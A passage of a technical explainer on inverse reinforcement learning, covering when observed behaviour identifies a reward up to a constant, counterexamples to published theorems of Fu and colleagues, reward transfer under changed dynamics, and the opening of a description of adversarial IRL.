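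### The condition on the potential

Two state-action rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by expected shaping, γE[Φ(s') | s,a] − Φ(s). The same is true of two state-only rewards, but their difference cannot depend on the action. The term Φ(s) never does. For γ above 0, the potential must therefore satisfy

E[Φ(s') | s,a] = E[Φ(s') | s,b] for every state s and all actions a and b.

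All actions in a state must give the potential the same expected next value.

Constant potentials always pass this test, and they add the same number to every reward. Any non-constant potential that passes must raise the rewards of some states relative to others, because different potentials always change the reward differently and constant potentials already produce every constant change. The reward is then ambiguous by more than an added constant.

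This gives the exact criterion in Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues. Provided that some state-only reward fits the policy, behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones that pass. Kang states an equivalent condition. For each action a other than the reference action a₀, Cao and colleagues collect the differences P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀) from their test for state-only rewards into a matrix with a row for each s and a column for each s'. Their criterion is that only constant vectors lie in the kernel of every one of these matrices, where the kernel is the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. An observer who knows the dynamics can check this before seeing any behaviour.

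The statement also allows γ = 0, but in that case behaviour gives no information about a state-only reward. If there are terminal states, the potential is zero at them. So if only constant potentials keep the reward state-only, the potential is zero everywhere, and behaviour determines even the reward's additive constant.

Sam's environment meets the criterion. Relaxing instead of partying raises the chance of being healthy next by 0.25 when Sam is healthy and by 0.40 when Sam is sick, so a potential passes only if Φ(healthy) = Φ(sick), which makes it constant. Suppose again that Sam gets 7 points for a healthy weekend and 0 for a sick one, with γ = 0.8 and λ = 1. The log-odds of relaxing over partying are then 2.21 when Sam is healthy and 3.54 when Sam is sick. Dividing them by 0.8 × 0.25 and 0.8 × 0.40 gives the same difference in value between health and sickness, about 11.06. The formula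 for the reward then yields

r(healthy) − r(sick) = log 0.90 − log 0.97 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.45) × 11.06 ≈ 7.

The observer recovers the gap of 7, but cannot tell whether the rewards are 7 and 0 or 107 and 100.

An environment can meet the criterion and still be of little use in practice. If the observer's estimate of the log-odds in the healthy state is off by 0.1, the inferred difference in value is off by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the two actions changed Sam's chance of staying healthy by only 0.001, the same error would shift the inferred difference by 125. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of such results depends on how well conditioned the equations are. They measure conditioning by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, because constant potentials always make the smallest zero.

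### A failure although every transition is possible

Consider an environment with three states and two actions. Each action has the same effect in every state.

| Action | Probability of state 1 next | Probability of state 2 next | Probability of state 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Adding 1 to the reward of state 1 and subtracting 1 from the reward of state 3 does not change the agent's behaviour. The expected change in the next step's reward is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 after a and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 after b, and it is also zero on every later step. Each state's value therefore changes only by the amount added to its own reward, which is the same for both actions. The potential behind this change is −1 in state 1, 0 in state 2 and 1 in state 3.

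Action a makes the two outer states more likely and b makes the middle state more likely, so the agent's choice depends only on how the outer states compare with the middle one on average. Since the current state doesn't affect where the agent goes next, the soft values of two states differ only by their rewards. The log-odds of a over b are therefore

γ(0.1r(1) − 0.2r(2) + 0.1r(3))/λ.

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the rewards (10, 0, 10), (20, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 20) all give log-odds of 1.8, so the agent chooses a with probability 0.86 in every state. An observer cannot tell whether the agent is rewarded in state 1, state 3 or both.

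The criterion gives one equation per state here, but all three are the same: 0.1Φ(1) − 0.2Φ(2) + 0.1Φ(3) = 0. Two linearly independent equations would make the potential constant. For example, if b led from state 2 to the three states with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the equation for state 2 would become Φ(1) = Φ(2). Together with the equation for states 1 and 3, this would make all three potentials equal.

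With at least two actions, the criterion gives more equations than there are differences between potentials, so an environment with no special structure will normally meet it. Fu, Luo and Levine tested their method on randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Such an environment has three equations per state, or 48 in all, for 15 differences. Their method recovered the true state-only reward up to a constant.

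Many realistic environments do have special structure, however, because the agent cannot influence every feature of the state. Suppose that Sam's state also records the weather, which changes at random whatever Sam does. A potential that depends only on the weather has the same expected next value for every action, so it passes the test. We may be able to infer from Sam's behaviour that partying is more fun in good health, but not how much Sam enjoys sunshine for its own sake.

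### Linked states

Fu and colleagues proposed a simpler condition, that all states are linked. Checking it requires knowing only which transitions are possible. Two states are 1-step linked if there is some state from which the agent can reach either in one step, by the same action or by different ones. Links also form chains, so if state 1 is linked to state 2 and state 2 to state 3, then state 1 is linked to state 3.

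Fu and colleagues call such dynamics decomposable. Cao and colleagues consider this name unfortunate, since the condition amounts to the states *not* splitting in a certain way, so they prefer "reward-decomposable".

In a deterministic environment, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Each action leads to a single next state, so the expected next potential is the potential of that state. A potential passes the test only if it takes the same value at all the states that the agent can reach in one step from s. The potential is therefore equal along any chain of links, so it is constant if all states are linked. If they are not, a potential of 1 in one linked group and 0 elsewhere passes the test but is not constant.

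The argument fails when actions have uncertain outcomes. Fu and colleagues state their theorem for all dynamics in which the states are linked, but their proof requires all the possible next states of a state to have the same potential, when only the average potentials have to agree. The three-state environment is a counterexample to the theorem, since its states are all linked: every state can follow every other.

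Cao and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample, in which every transition is possible but the agent has only one action. All the states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about the reward. Requiring the actions to have different effects is not enough to repair the theorem because, as Kang explains, two different distributions over next states can give a non-constant potential the same average, as a and b do in the three-state environment.

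Corollary 4 of Cao and colleagues repairs the result by adding a rank condition. If n states can follow a given state, at least n of the actions available there must have linearly independent next-state distributions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. When this holds for every state, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is reward-decomposable.

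To see why, let s' be a possible next state of s. The rank condition makes it possible to find weights c(a), some of them perhaps negative, for which Σ c(a)P(·|s,a) puts probability 1 on s' and 0 on all other states. The weights add up to 1 because each distribution does. If a potential passes the test, all actions in s give it the same expected next value m, so

Φ(s') = Σ c(a)E[Φ | s,a] = m.

This holds for every possible next state of s, so the potential takes the same value at all of them, just as in a deterministic environment.

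The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. The altered three-state environment, in which b has a different effect in state 2, has three possible next states but only two actions, so it violates the rank condition. Even so, only constant potentials pass. Corollary 3 therefore remains the test to use when there are fewer actions than possible next states.

### States that alternate between two groups

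Reward-decomposability is necessary in every environment, deterministic or stochastic. Suppose a robot on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at each step, and its moves always succeed. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour. Each square is therefore linked to all the squares of its own colour and to none of the other colour.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and we add 9 to the reward of each white square and −10 to the reward of each black square. Starting on white, the robot gains 9 now and loses a discounted 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the next step, and this cancellation repeats forever. The values of white squares stay the same, and those of black squares fall by 10. Every move takes the robot to a square of the other colour, so the change affects all moves from a given square equally, and the robot makes the same choices as before.

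Any other pair of numbers would also leave the choices unchanged, because the robot can't control when it stands on which colour. For instance, adding 50 to the white squares and nothing to the black ones changes the robot's return by an amount that depends only on the colour of its first square. Behaviour can therefore reveal how the rewards of squares of the same colour compare, but not how white compares with black.

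Letting the robot wait on a single square removes the ambiguity. It can then reach both colours from that square in one step, which links all the squares on the board. Its choice between waiting and moving there provides the missing comparison between the colours. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a waiting option in every state, but on the chessboard one square is enough.

| Environment | Are all states linked? | Does the rank condition hold? | Does behaviour identify the reward up to a constant? |
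|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, without weather | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three states, same effects everywhere | Yes | No | No |
| Three states, b altered in state 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One action, several states, all transitions possible | Yes | No | No |
| Chessboard | No | Yes | No |
| Chessboard with one waiting square | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cao and colleagues give a similar description of all environments that are not reward-decomposable. Each has two sets of states, S₀ and S₁, where S₁ does not contain every state and the agent is in S₀ at one step exactly when it is in S₁ at the next. On the chessboard, these are the white and the black squares. The two sets can overlap. For example, if the agent starts in a state that it can never re-enter, S₀ can be all states and S₁ all states except the starting one. Behaviour then does not constrain the starting state's reward, because the agent collects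 it once whatever it does.

### Strictly optimal agents

A strictly optimal agent shows only which action is best, so its behaviour yields inequalities instead of equations. For state-only rewards, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the result from the Bellman equation. Since r(s) drops out of any comparison between actions, the policy is optimal exactly when

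E[V^π(s') | s,π(s)] ≥ E[V^π(s') | s,a] for every state s and action a,

where π(s) is the action that the policy takes in s. The values V^π are linear functions of the rewards. In matrix form, the condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_a contains the next-state probabilities for action a, and P_π contains those for the policy's own actions.

If Sam gets 7 points when healthy and 0 when sick, the optimal policy is always to relax. Under that policy, the difference in value between health and sickness is (r(healthy) − r(sick))/0.64. Relaxing makes health more likely in both states, so both inequalities reduce to r(healthy) ≥ r(sick). The observer could recover the gap of 7 from the soft-optimal policy, but learns from the optimal policy only that the gap is not negative.

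How much the inequalities narrow down the reward also depends on the policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that, among state-only rewards between −1 and 1, the set that fits one policy can have a different volume from the set that fits another. In Sam's environment, half of these rewards fit the policy of always relaxing. The policy of partying when healthy and relaxing when sick fits only rewards that are equal in both states, so its set has zero volume.

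An algorithm that must return a single reward needs a further rule for choosing one. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell originally used a maximum-margin rule, which favours rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the rule as maximising the sum of the margins in all states, minus a penalty for large rewards. For Sam, the sum of the margins is 1.02 times the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards must lie between −10 and 10, a penalty weight below 1.02 gives 10 for health and −10 for sickness, and a weight above 1.02 gives 0 for both. The inferred gap is therefore 20 or 0, and the true gap of 7 does not affect which.

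Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. The first is representational, since multiplying a state-only reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the optimal policies in any environment. They remove this ambiguity by rescaling each non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A constant reward is a special case because it makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. The second source is experimental, since a single environment may not give the agent the choices that would separate two rewards.

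Soft-optimal behaviour determines the scale of the rewards only if the observer knows λ. Doubling both Sam's rewards and λ leaves every action probability unchanged, so rewards of 14 and 0 with λ = 2 fit the behaviour as well as 7 and 0 with λ = 1. If λ is unknown, the scale is as undetermined as it is for a strictly optimal agent.

An experimenter who can choose the dynamics freely can remove the experimental ambiguity to any desired accuracy, even if the agent is strictly optimal. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. Each experiment can test many pairs at once and eliminate half of the candidates for the best state, so about log₂ n experiments are enough to find the best of n states. The same method finds the worst state.

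The experimenter then makes it impossible to leave the best and worst states. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay for ever or enter a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, staying is worth 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. Repeatedly halving the range of possible α values locates the indifference point for all these states in parallel. The total number of experiments grows only with log(n/ε), where ε is the largest error allowed in any state's rescaled reward.

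Amin and Singh also tested a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They applied Ng and Russell's rule to many mazes, one at a time, with many penalty weights and complete knowledge of the agent's policy. Even the best combination of maze and weight left an error of more than 5 points at the worst square.

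## Whether a learned reward survives a change of dynamics

Suppose the courier gets better tyres, and the risk of a puncture on the short road falls from 20 to 5 per cent. Under the true rewards of 10 for a delivery and −20 for a puncture, the short road is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, which is 5.5 more than the long road. The scheme (0, 20) explained the courier's behaviour on the old tyres equally well. But under that scheme the short road is worth only 0.05 × 20 = 1 on the new tyres, so an agent maximising it would take the long road, which is worth 3.

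| Scheme (delivery, puncture) | Short road at 5% risk | Short road at 20% risk | Short road at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −20), the true rewards | 8.5 | 4 | −2 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 20) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The state-action reward in this class, which amounts to the scheme (4, 4), leads to the right choice on the better tyres. On worn tyres with a 40 per cent risk, it leads to choosing the short road, which loses 5 points per journey.

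A common reason to learn a reward is transfer, which means using the reward in a different environment, for example on a real robot after learning it in a simulator with slightly different dynamics. Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour in the original environment can copy the policy without learning a reward.

### Redistributed rewards under new dynamics

The courier's case is an instance of Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues. Let P₁ be the original dynamics and P₂ the new ones. For any transition reward R₁ and any function L of states and actions, some redistribution R₂ of R₁ under P₁ has expected reward L(s,a) under P₂ for every state-action pair whose next-state probabilities have changed.

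To prove this, take one such pair and let d(s') = P₂(s'|s,a) − P₁(s'|s,a). Let m be the average of d under P₁, and set

R₂(s,a,s') = R₁(s,a,s') + k(d(s') − m).

The added term averages k(m − m) = 0 under P₁, so this is a redistribution. Under P₂ it averages

k(Σ P₂(s'|s,a)d(s') − Σ P₁(s'|s,a)d(s')) = k Σ d(s')².

The sum of squares is positive because the two distributions differ, so we can choose k to give the new expected reward any value. Pairs whose probabilities have not changed can keep their original rewards.

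For the courier, d is 0.15 for a delivery and −0.15 for a puncture, so Σ d² = 0.045 and m = 0.09. Moving the new average from 8.5 to 1 requires k = −7.5/0.045, or about −167. This lowers the delivery reward by 10 and raises the puncture reward by 40, which gives the scheme (0, 20).

If the dynamics change for every state-action pair, a redistribution can make any policy optimal in the new environment. A change at a single pair (s,a) can be enough to mislead an agent. If s offers another action, a high enough L(s,a) makes a the only optimal action in s, and a low enough L(s,a) keeps a from being optimal.

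Skalse and colleagues conclude that a data source cannot guarantee transfer to new dynamics if we could compute its data from a Q-function. Optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies all fall into this category. The theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, because they determine the reward of every possible transition. Those rewards are all we need to calculate the value of the short road at any risk of puncture.

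The theorem sets no limit on the size of the rewards, which matters when the dynamics change only slightly. Suppose the risk of a puncture falls from 20 to 19.9 per cent. A redistributed scheme would value the short road at 1 instead of 4.03 only if it assigned −596 to a delivery and 2,404 to a puncture. If we know that all rewards lie between −20 and 20, the schemes that fit the old behaviour value the short road between 3.98 and 4.03, and all of them lead to the right choice. Limiting the rewards therefore keeps the choice correct under small changes in the dynamics, unless two actions are almost equally good.

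The old behaviour does not constrain the reward for a transition that was impossible under the old dynamics. If roadworks create a 10 per cent risk of a puncture on the long road, the road's value depends on such a reward, and an algorithm that starts with every reward at zero may leave it at zero. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about environments with very different reachable states, where the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

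### Shaping under new dynamics

Whether potential shaping is harmful depends on the form of the reward. In a transition reward, the added term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) contains no probabilities and telescopes along every run, whatever dynamics produced it. This is why shaping a transition reward preserves the soft-optimal policy under all dynamics, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves.

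A state-action reward contains the average γE[Φ(s') | s,a] − Φ(s) instead. If the dynamics change from P₁ to P₂, this average is out of date. It then differs from correct expected shaping by

γ(E₁[Φ(s') | s,a] − E₂[Φ(s') | s,a]),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the old and new dynamics.

Suppose an agent's true reward is zero everywhere. From the starting state, action a leads to state x and action b leads to state y, and both x and y lead to a terminal state. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(x) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for moving to x and −10 to the reward for leaving it. In state-action form, the 9 is assigned to taking action a in the starting state.

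If a and b now swap destinations, the 9 stays with action a in the state-action form, although a no longer leads to x.

| Reward | a, original | b, original | a, swapped | b, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped transition reward | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Shaped state-action reward | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 − 9 = −9 |

The entries are returns from the starting state. Under the true reward, the two actions are equally good in both environments, but under the learned state-action reward, the return after the swap is 18 points higher for action a than for action b. Even if the true return were 5 points higher for action b, an agent that acted optimally for the learned reward would choose action a and lose those 5 points.

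The same thing can happen with log π(a|s), the reward that fitted Sam's behaviour when v was set to zero. Suppose that a medicine gives Sam a 50 per cent chance of recovery after either action. Relaxing no longer improves his chance of recovery, so only the immediate rewards of 2 for partying and 0 for relaxing matter. Sam would now party with probability 0.88 when sick, but the log π reward predicts 0.13, the same as before the medicine.

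Some predictions are still reliable. If the dynamics stay the same and partying becomes more expensive by a known amount, every reward that fits the old behaviour gives the same prediction. Subtracting the known cost from both the true reward and a shaped version of it doesn't change the expected shaping by which they differ, so the difference is still harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that some important classes of prediction are reliable even when the reward is only partly identified.

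### Does a robust reward have to be state-only?

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward under each of them. Their Theorem 5.2 is that a reward R'(s,a,s') that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. They use this result to argue for learning state-only rewards.

As stated, the theorem is false. Take a true reward r(s) and any potential Φ that is not constant, and let

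R'(s,a,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This reward depends on the next state, but it has the same soft-optimal policy as r(s) under all dynamics, by the shaping result in the primer.

The published proof consists of one example. An agent in state S can take action a to reach state A or action b to reach state B, and it then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. Fu and colleagues move these rewards one step earlier, so that the learned reward is 1 for taking action a in S, −1 for taking action b in S, and 0 otherwise. When the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the learned reward keeps taking action a and now visits B repeatedly. The proof uses γ = 1, but the argument also works for γ < 1.

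The learned reward in this example is a state-action reward. If it were a transition reward, the agent would receive 1 for moving from S to A and −1 for moving from S to B, whichever action caused the move. After the swap, the agent would take b and correctly visit A. Proving the theorem also requires an argument about every reward that depends on the action or the next state, so one example of failure is not enough. The main text of the paper has the same gap, because it claims that changes in dynamics can break shaped transition rewards but illustrates this with a state-action reward.

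*f-IRL* (2020), which presents another IRL method, repeats the theorem and cites the same proof. Its definition of a disentangled reward lets the true reward depend on s, a and s'. That definition allows an even simpler counterexample, since any true reward is disentangled with respect to itself.

Suppose that every state has at least two actions and that there are no terminal states. Then a learned reward R' is robust, meaning that it has the same soft-optimal policy as the true transition reward R under all dynamics, exactly when the difference D = R' − R is potential shaping.

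To prove this, recall that equal policies under given dynamics mean that the average of D is expected shaping for some potential. We have to show that one potential works for all dynamics. First let every action leave the agent in its current state. Then D(s,a,s) = γΦ(s) − Φ(s) for every action, which fixes Φ(s) as −D(s,a,s)/(1 − γ). Next choose two different states s and s', and let a single action a lead from s to s' while all other actions still leave the agent in place. Those other actions force the potential to have the same values at s and s' as before. The action a then gives

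D(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

and this holds for every choice of s, a and s'. The result agrees with a fact that Fu and colleagues take from the 1999 paper on potential shaping: without knowledge of the dynamics, shaping is the only kind of change that preserves optimal policies.

The result also yields a correct version of Theorem 5.2. If R and R' are both state-action rewards, D cannot depend on s', so for γ above 0 the potential must be constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant. So if the true reward is state-only, a robust state-action reward must be state-only too, and if the true reward depends on the action, no state-only reward can be robust.

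### When a state-only reward transfers

Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues shows that a learned state-only reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only, both rewards have the same soft-optimal policy in the training environment, and that environment is reward-decomposable.

The last condition is too weak when actions have uncertain outcomes. In the three-state environment of the previous section, suppose the true reward is (20, 0, 0) and an algorithm learns (0, 0, 20), which fits the behaviour equally well. In a new environment where a always leads to state 1 and b always leads to state 3, an agent with the learned reward will almost always choose b. It will earn almost no true reward, although it could have earned nearly 20 points per step.

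The corrected theorem replaces reward-decomposability with the exact criterion of Cao and colleagues, which allows only constant potentials. For γ above 0, the learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, so it has the same soft-optimal policy under all dynamics without terminal states. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the original condition but also requires deterministic dynamics, under which the two conditions are equivalent.

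*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different fix. It requires the matrix P − I to have rank n − 1, where P contains the transition probabilities between the n states and I is the identity matrix. The three-state environment also meets this condition. Under either action, all rows of P are the same, so P − I maps only constant vectors to zero and has rank 2. The condition therefore does not guarantee transfer for a method that learns from behaviour alone.

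The leftover constant is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long it keeps earning rewards. If the new environment has a terminal state with zero reward, adding a positive constant everywhere else encourages the agent to avoid that state, and adding a negative constant encourages it to finish quickly. The effect can be large. The primer cites a finding that in Hopper, a simulated robot whose episodes can end early, a fixed positive reward for every step before the end is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour.

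Fu and colleagues tested transfer with adversarial IRL, an algorithm that can learn either a state-only or a state-action reward. In random environments with 16 states, the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. After they replaced the transition probabilities, the learned state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward led to a policy only marginally better than random. In a maze, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal after a wall moved.

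Their hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards and then had two of its legs disabled and shrunk. Training on the learned state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward and −58.8 for reusing a policy that imitated the original runner. The learned reward was useful but far from a full substitute for the true one. In the random environments, the state-only version also had an advantage because the true reward depended only on the state, as that version assumes.

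When that assumption is wrong, a state-only reward can transfer badly. The observer who assumed a state-only reward for the courier inferred that a puncture is worth 5.56 more than a delivery. With a puncture risk of 40 per cent, this reward favours the short road by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.56 = 2 points, when the long road is actually better by 5.

### Watching one agent in several environments

Data from a second environment can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward to states. Suppose that an observer watches Sam both before and after the medicine. Afterwards, the log-odds of partying when sick are 2, and since both actions now have the same effect on Sam's health, this is the difference between their immediate rewards. Before the medicine, the log-odds were −1.93. If d is the original difference in value between health and sickness, then

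−1.93 = 2 − 0.8 × 0.4d,

so d is about 12.28. The formula for rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy then gives all four of Sam's rewards up to a common constant. In particular, partying is worth 3 more than relaxing when Sam is healthy.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this always works. Any remaining ambiguity must be expected shaping in both environments at once, possibly with different potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂. The pair is value-distinguishing when

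γE₁[Φ₁(s') | s,a] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s') | s,a] − Φ₂(s) for every s and a

holds only for constant potentials. Behaviour in the two environments then identifies a shared state-action reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues (2022) expressed this as a condition on the rank of a matrix. In the notation of the section on shaping, the matrix consists of E − γP₁ and E − γP₂ side by side, with a row for each state-action pair and 2n columns. The condition is that its rank is 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n because constant potentials produce the same changes in both environments.

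For Sam, the matrix has four columns and needs rank 3. The original environment and the one with the medicine together reach that rank. The original and the altered dynamics in Batra's comparison reach only rank 2, even though all four probabilities differ. Those two environments give the same advantages for every state-action reward, so exactly the same reward changes are expected shaping in both. For instance, a potential of 10 for health and 0 for sickness in the original has the same effect as 10.5 and −2 in the altered version. Watching Sam in the altered environment as well therefore adds no information about the reward, but every state-action reward that fits Sam's behaviour in one of these environments transfers perfectly to the other.

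Transfer to one particular environment can therefore require less than full identification, but this does not extend to transfer to many environments. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) recall a theorem from their 2023 paper. For state-action rewards, exact transfer to a full-dimensional set of dynamics is guaranteed if and only if the data identify the reward up to a constant. A set is full-dimensional if it contains some dynamics along with all sufficiently small changes to them.

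### Nearly identical environments and finite data

These results assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the rank condition holds but is almost useless with finite data. The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

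The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But with β = 0.01 and λ = 1, the opposite reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, fits the behaviour almost as well. In the first environment, actions have no consequences, so the agent chooses at random under either reward. In the second, the probability of the unusual action in state 0 is about 0.498 under the true reward and 0.502 under its opposite. An observer would need about 50,000 choices in that state to separate these probabilities by two standard errors.

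The mistake matters in a third environment, where one action in state 1 leads to state 0 and every other choice leads to state 1. A soft-optimal agent leaves state 1 with probability 0.34 under the true reward and 0.64 under the opposite reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart two linear spaces are. Each space contains the reward changes that count as expected shaping in one environment. Both spaces always include the constant changes, so the first angle is zero. The second angle indicates how easily data can separate the remaining changes.

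| Pair of environments | Rank condition | Second principal angle |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, original and altered dynamics | Fails | 0° |
| Two-state example with β = 0.01 | Holds | 0.4° |
| Sam, before and after the medicine | Holds | 21° |

They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its optimal policy loses at most ε under the true reward in each of them, with the entropy bonus included. They prove that such transfer to any dynamics is possible after learning from at least two experts who have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments. With a single expert, they guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. Both results hold even if the experts' behaviour is only approximately optimal for the learned reward, which is the most that finite data can ensure.

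### Choosing where to observe the agent

If environments differ so much in what they reveal, an observer who can choose among them should choose carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies an observer who has a fixed list of possible dynamics and, in each round, selects one and watches an expert act under it. This suits cases where demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, such as a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

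The method measures the information in an environment by how strongly the soft-optimal policy there responds to small changes in the reward. The observer first cycles through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment that would add the most information to what earlier demonstrations have provided.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are on the list, although the length of the warm-up does. For an environment outside the list, the loss has a second part that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It comes from features of the reward that matter in that environment but that no listed environment reveals. The proof assumes that the observer knows λ and that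 the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions.

One experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and each method received a list of ten dynamics. The dynamics on the "uniform" lists all differed strongly from one another, while the "uneven" lists mixed similar and dissimilar ones. After 100 demonstrations, each method was scored by its worst loss over 1,000 dynamics that were not on the list. The table gives the mean of these losses over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

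| Method | Uniform list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| An earlier method that designs environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the uniform lists, most of the improvement came from using several environments instead of one, and how the observer chose among them mattered little. On the uneven lists, active choice without warm-up reduced the loss by about a third compared with taking the environments in turn. On both kinds of list, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a copied policy, which weakens the common argument that rewards transfer better than policies.

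The warm-up that the theory requires did not help in this experiment, and it slowed learning in a second one, which used 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three rewarded goals. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The active method often selected mazes with no route to any goal. The expert moves at random in these mazes, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward.

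### What several environments reveal about transition rewards

The guarantees from Cao et al., Rolland et al., Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin et al. all assume that the agent has the same state-action reward in every environment. They do not cover transition rewards, because the average of R(s,a,s') over successor states changes with the dynamics. The courier's average reward for taking the short road is 4 on the old tyres and 8.5 on the new ones, so there is no shared r(s,a) to identify.

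Several environments can still help, as Skalse and colleagues suggest, but the observer has to model the next state explicitly. Suppose the observer sees the soft-optimal courier choose between the roads on both sets of tyres and knows that λ = 1. The log-odds of taking the short road are 1 on the old tyres and 5.5 on the new ones. If x, y and z are the rewards for a short-road delivery, a puncture and a long-road delivery, then

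0.8x + 0.2y − z = 1,

0.95x + 0.05y − z = 5.5.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.15(x − y) = 4.5, so a puncture is 30 points worse than a delivery on the same road. The first equation then gives x − z = 7. With a puncture risk of q, the short road is better than the long one by 7 − 30q points, which is correct for every q. An observer who assumed a shared state-action reward would have found the two log-odds contradictory, because such a reward implies that the gap between the roads stays the same.

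Larger problems generally need more than two environments. With n states and k actions, behaviour in each environment reveals at most n(k − 1) numbers. Apart from potential shaping, which the observer can ignore, a transition reward has n²k − n numbers to determine, so the observer needs at least (nk − 1)/(k − 1) environments. For Sam this means at least three, whereas two can be enough for a state-action reward.

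For a 100-square grid with four moves, the same formula gives at least 133 environments. The observer needs fewer if some transitions are impossible in every environment of interest. On the grid where the robot can slip in any direction, only 1,584 of the 40,000 transitions are possible. If changes in the dynamics affect only how often the robot slips, the observer needs at least (1,584 − 100)/300 environments, which rounds up to five. Both numbers are minimums, and the observer would need more if the environments were too similar.

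## How inverse reinforcement learning methods choose the reward's inputs

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the one an IRL method returns depends partly on the inputs its designer gives the reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the algorithm used in the transfer experiments of Fu and colleagues, is useful for studying this because it can run with either a state-only or a state-action reward.

### How AIRL works

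AIRL trains two models against each other. One is a policy, the learner, which should end up behaving like the expert. The other is a classifier, the discriminator, which takes a single transition (s,a,s') and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the learner. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / (exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy, which is known, and f is a learned score. The odds that the transition came from the expert are exp(f)/π(a|s). Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for actions that are common only because the learner currently favours them.

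Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and collect transitions.
2. Adjust f to raise D on the expert's transitions and lower it on the learner's.
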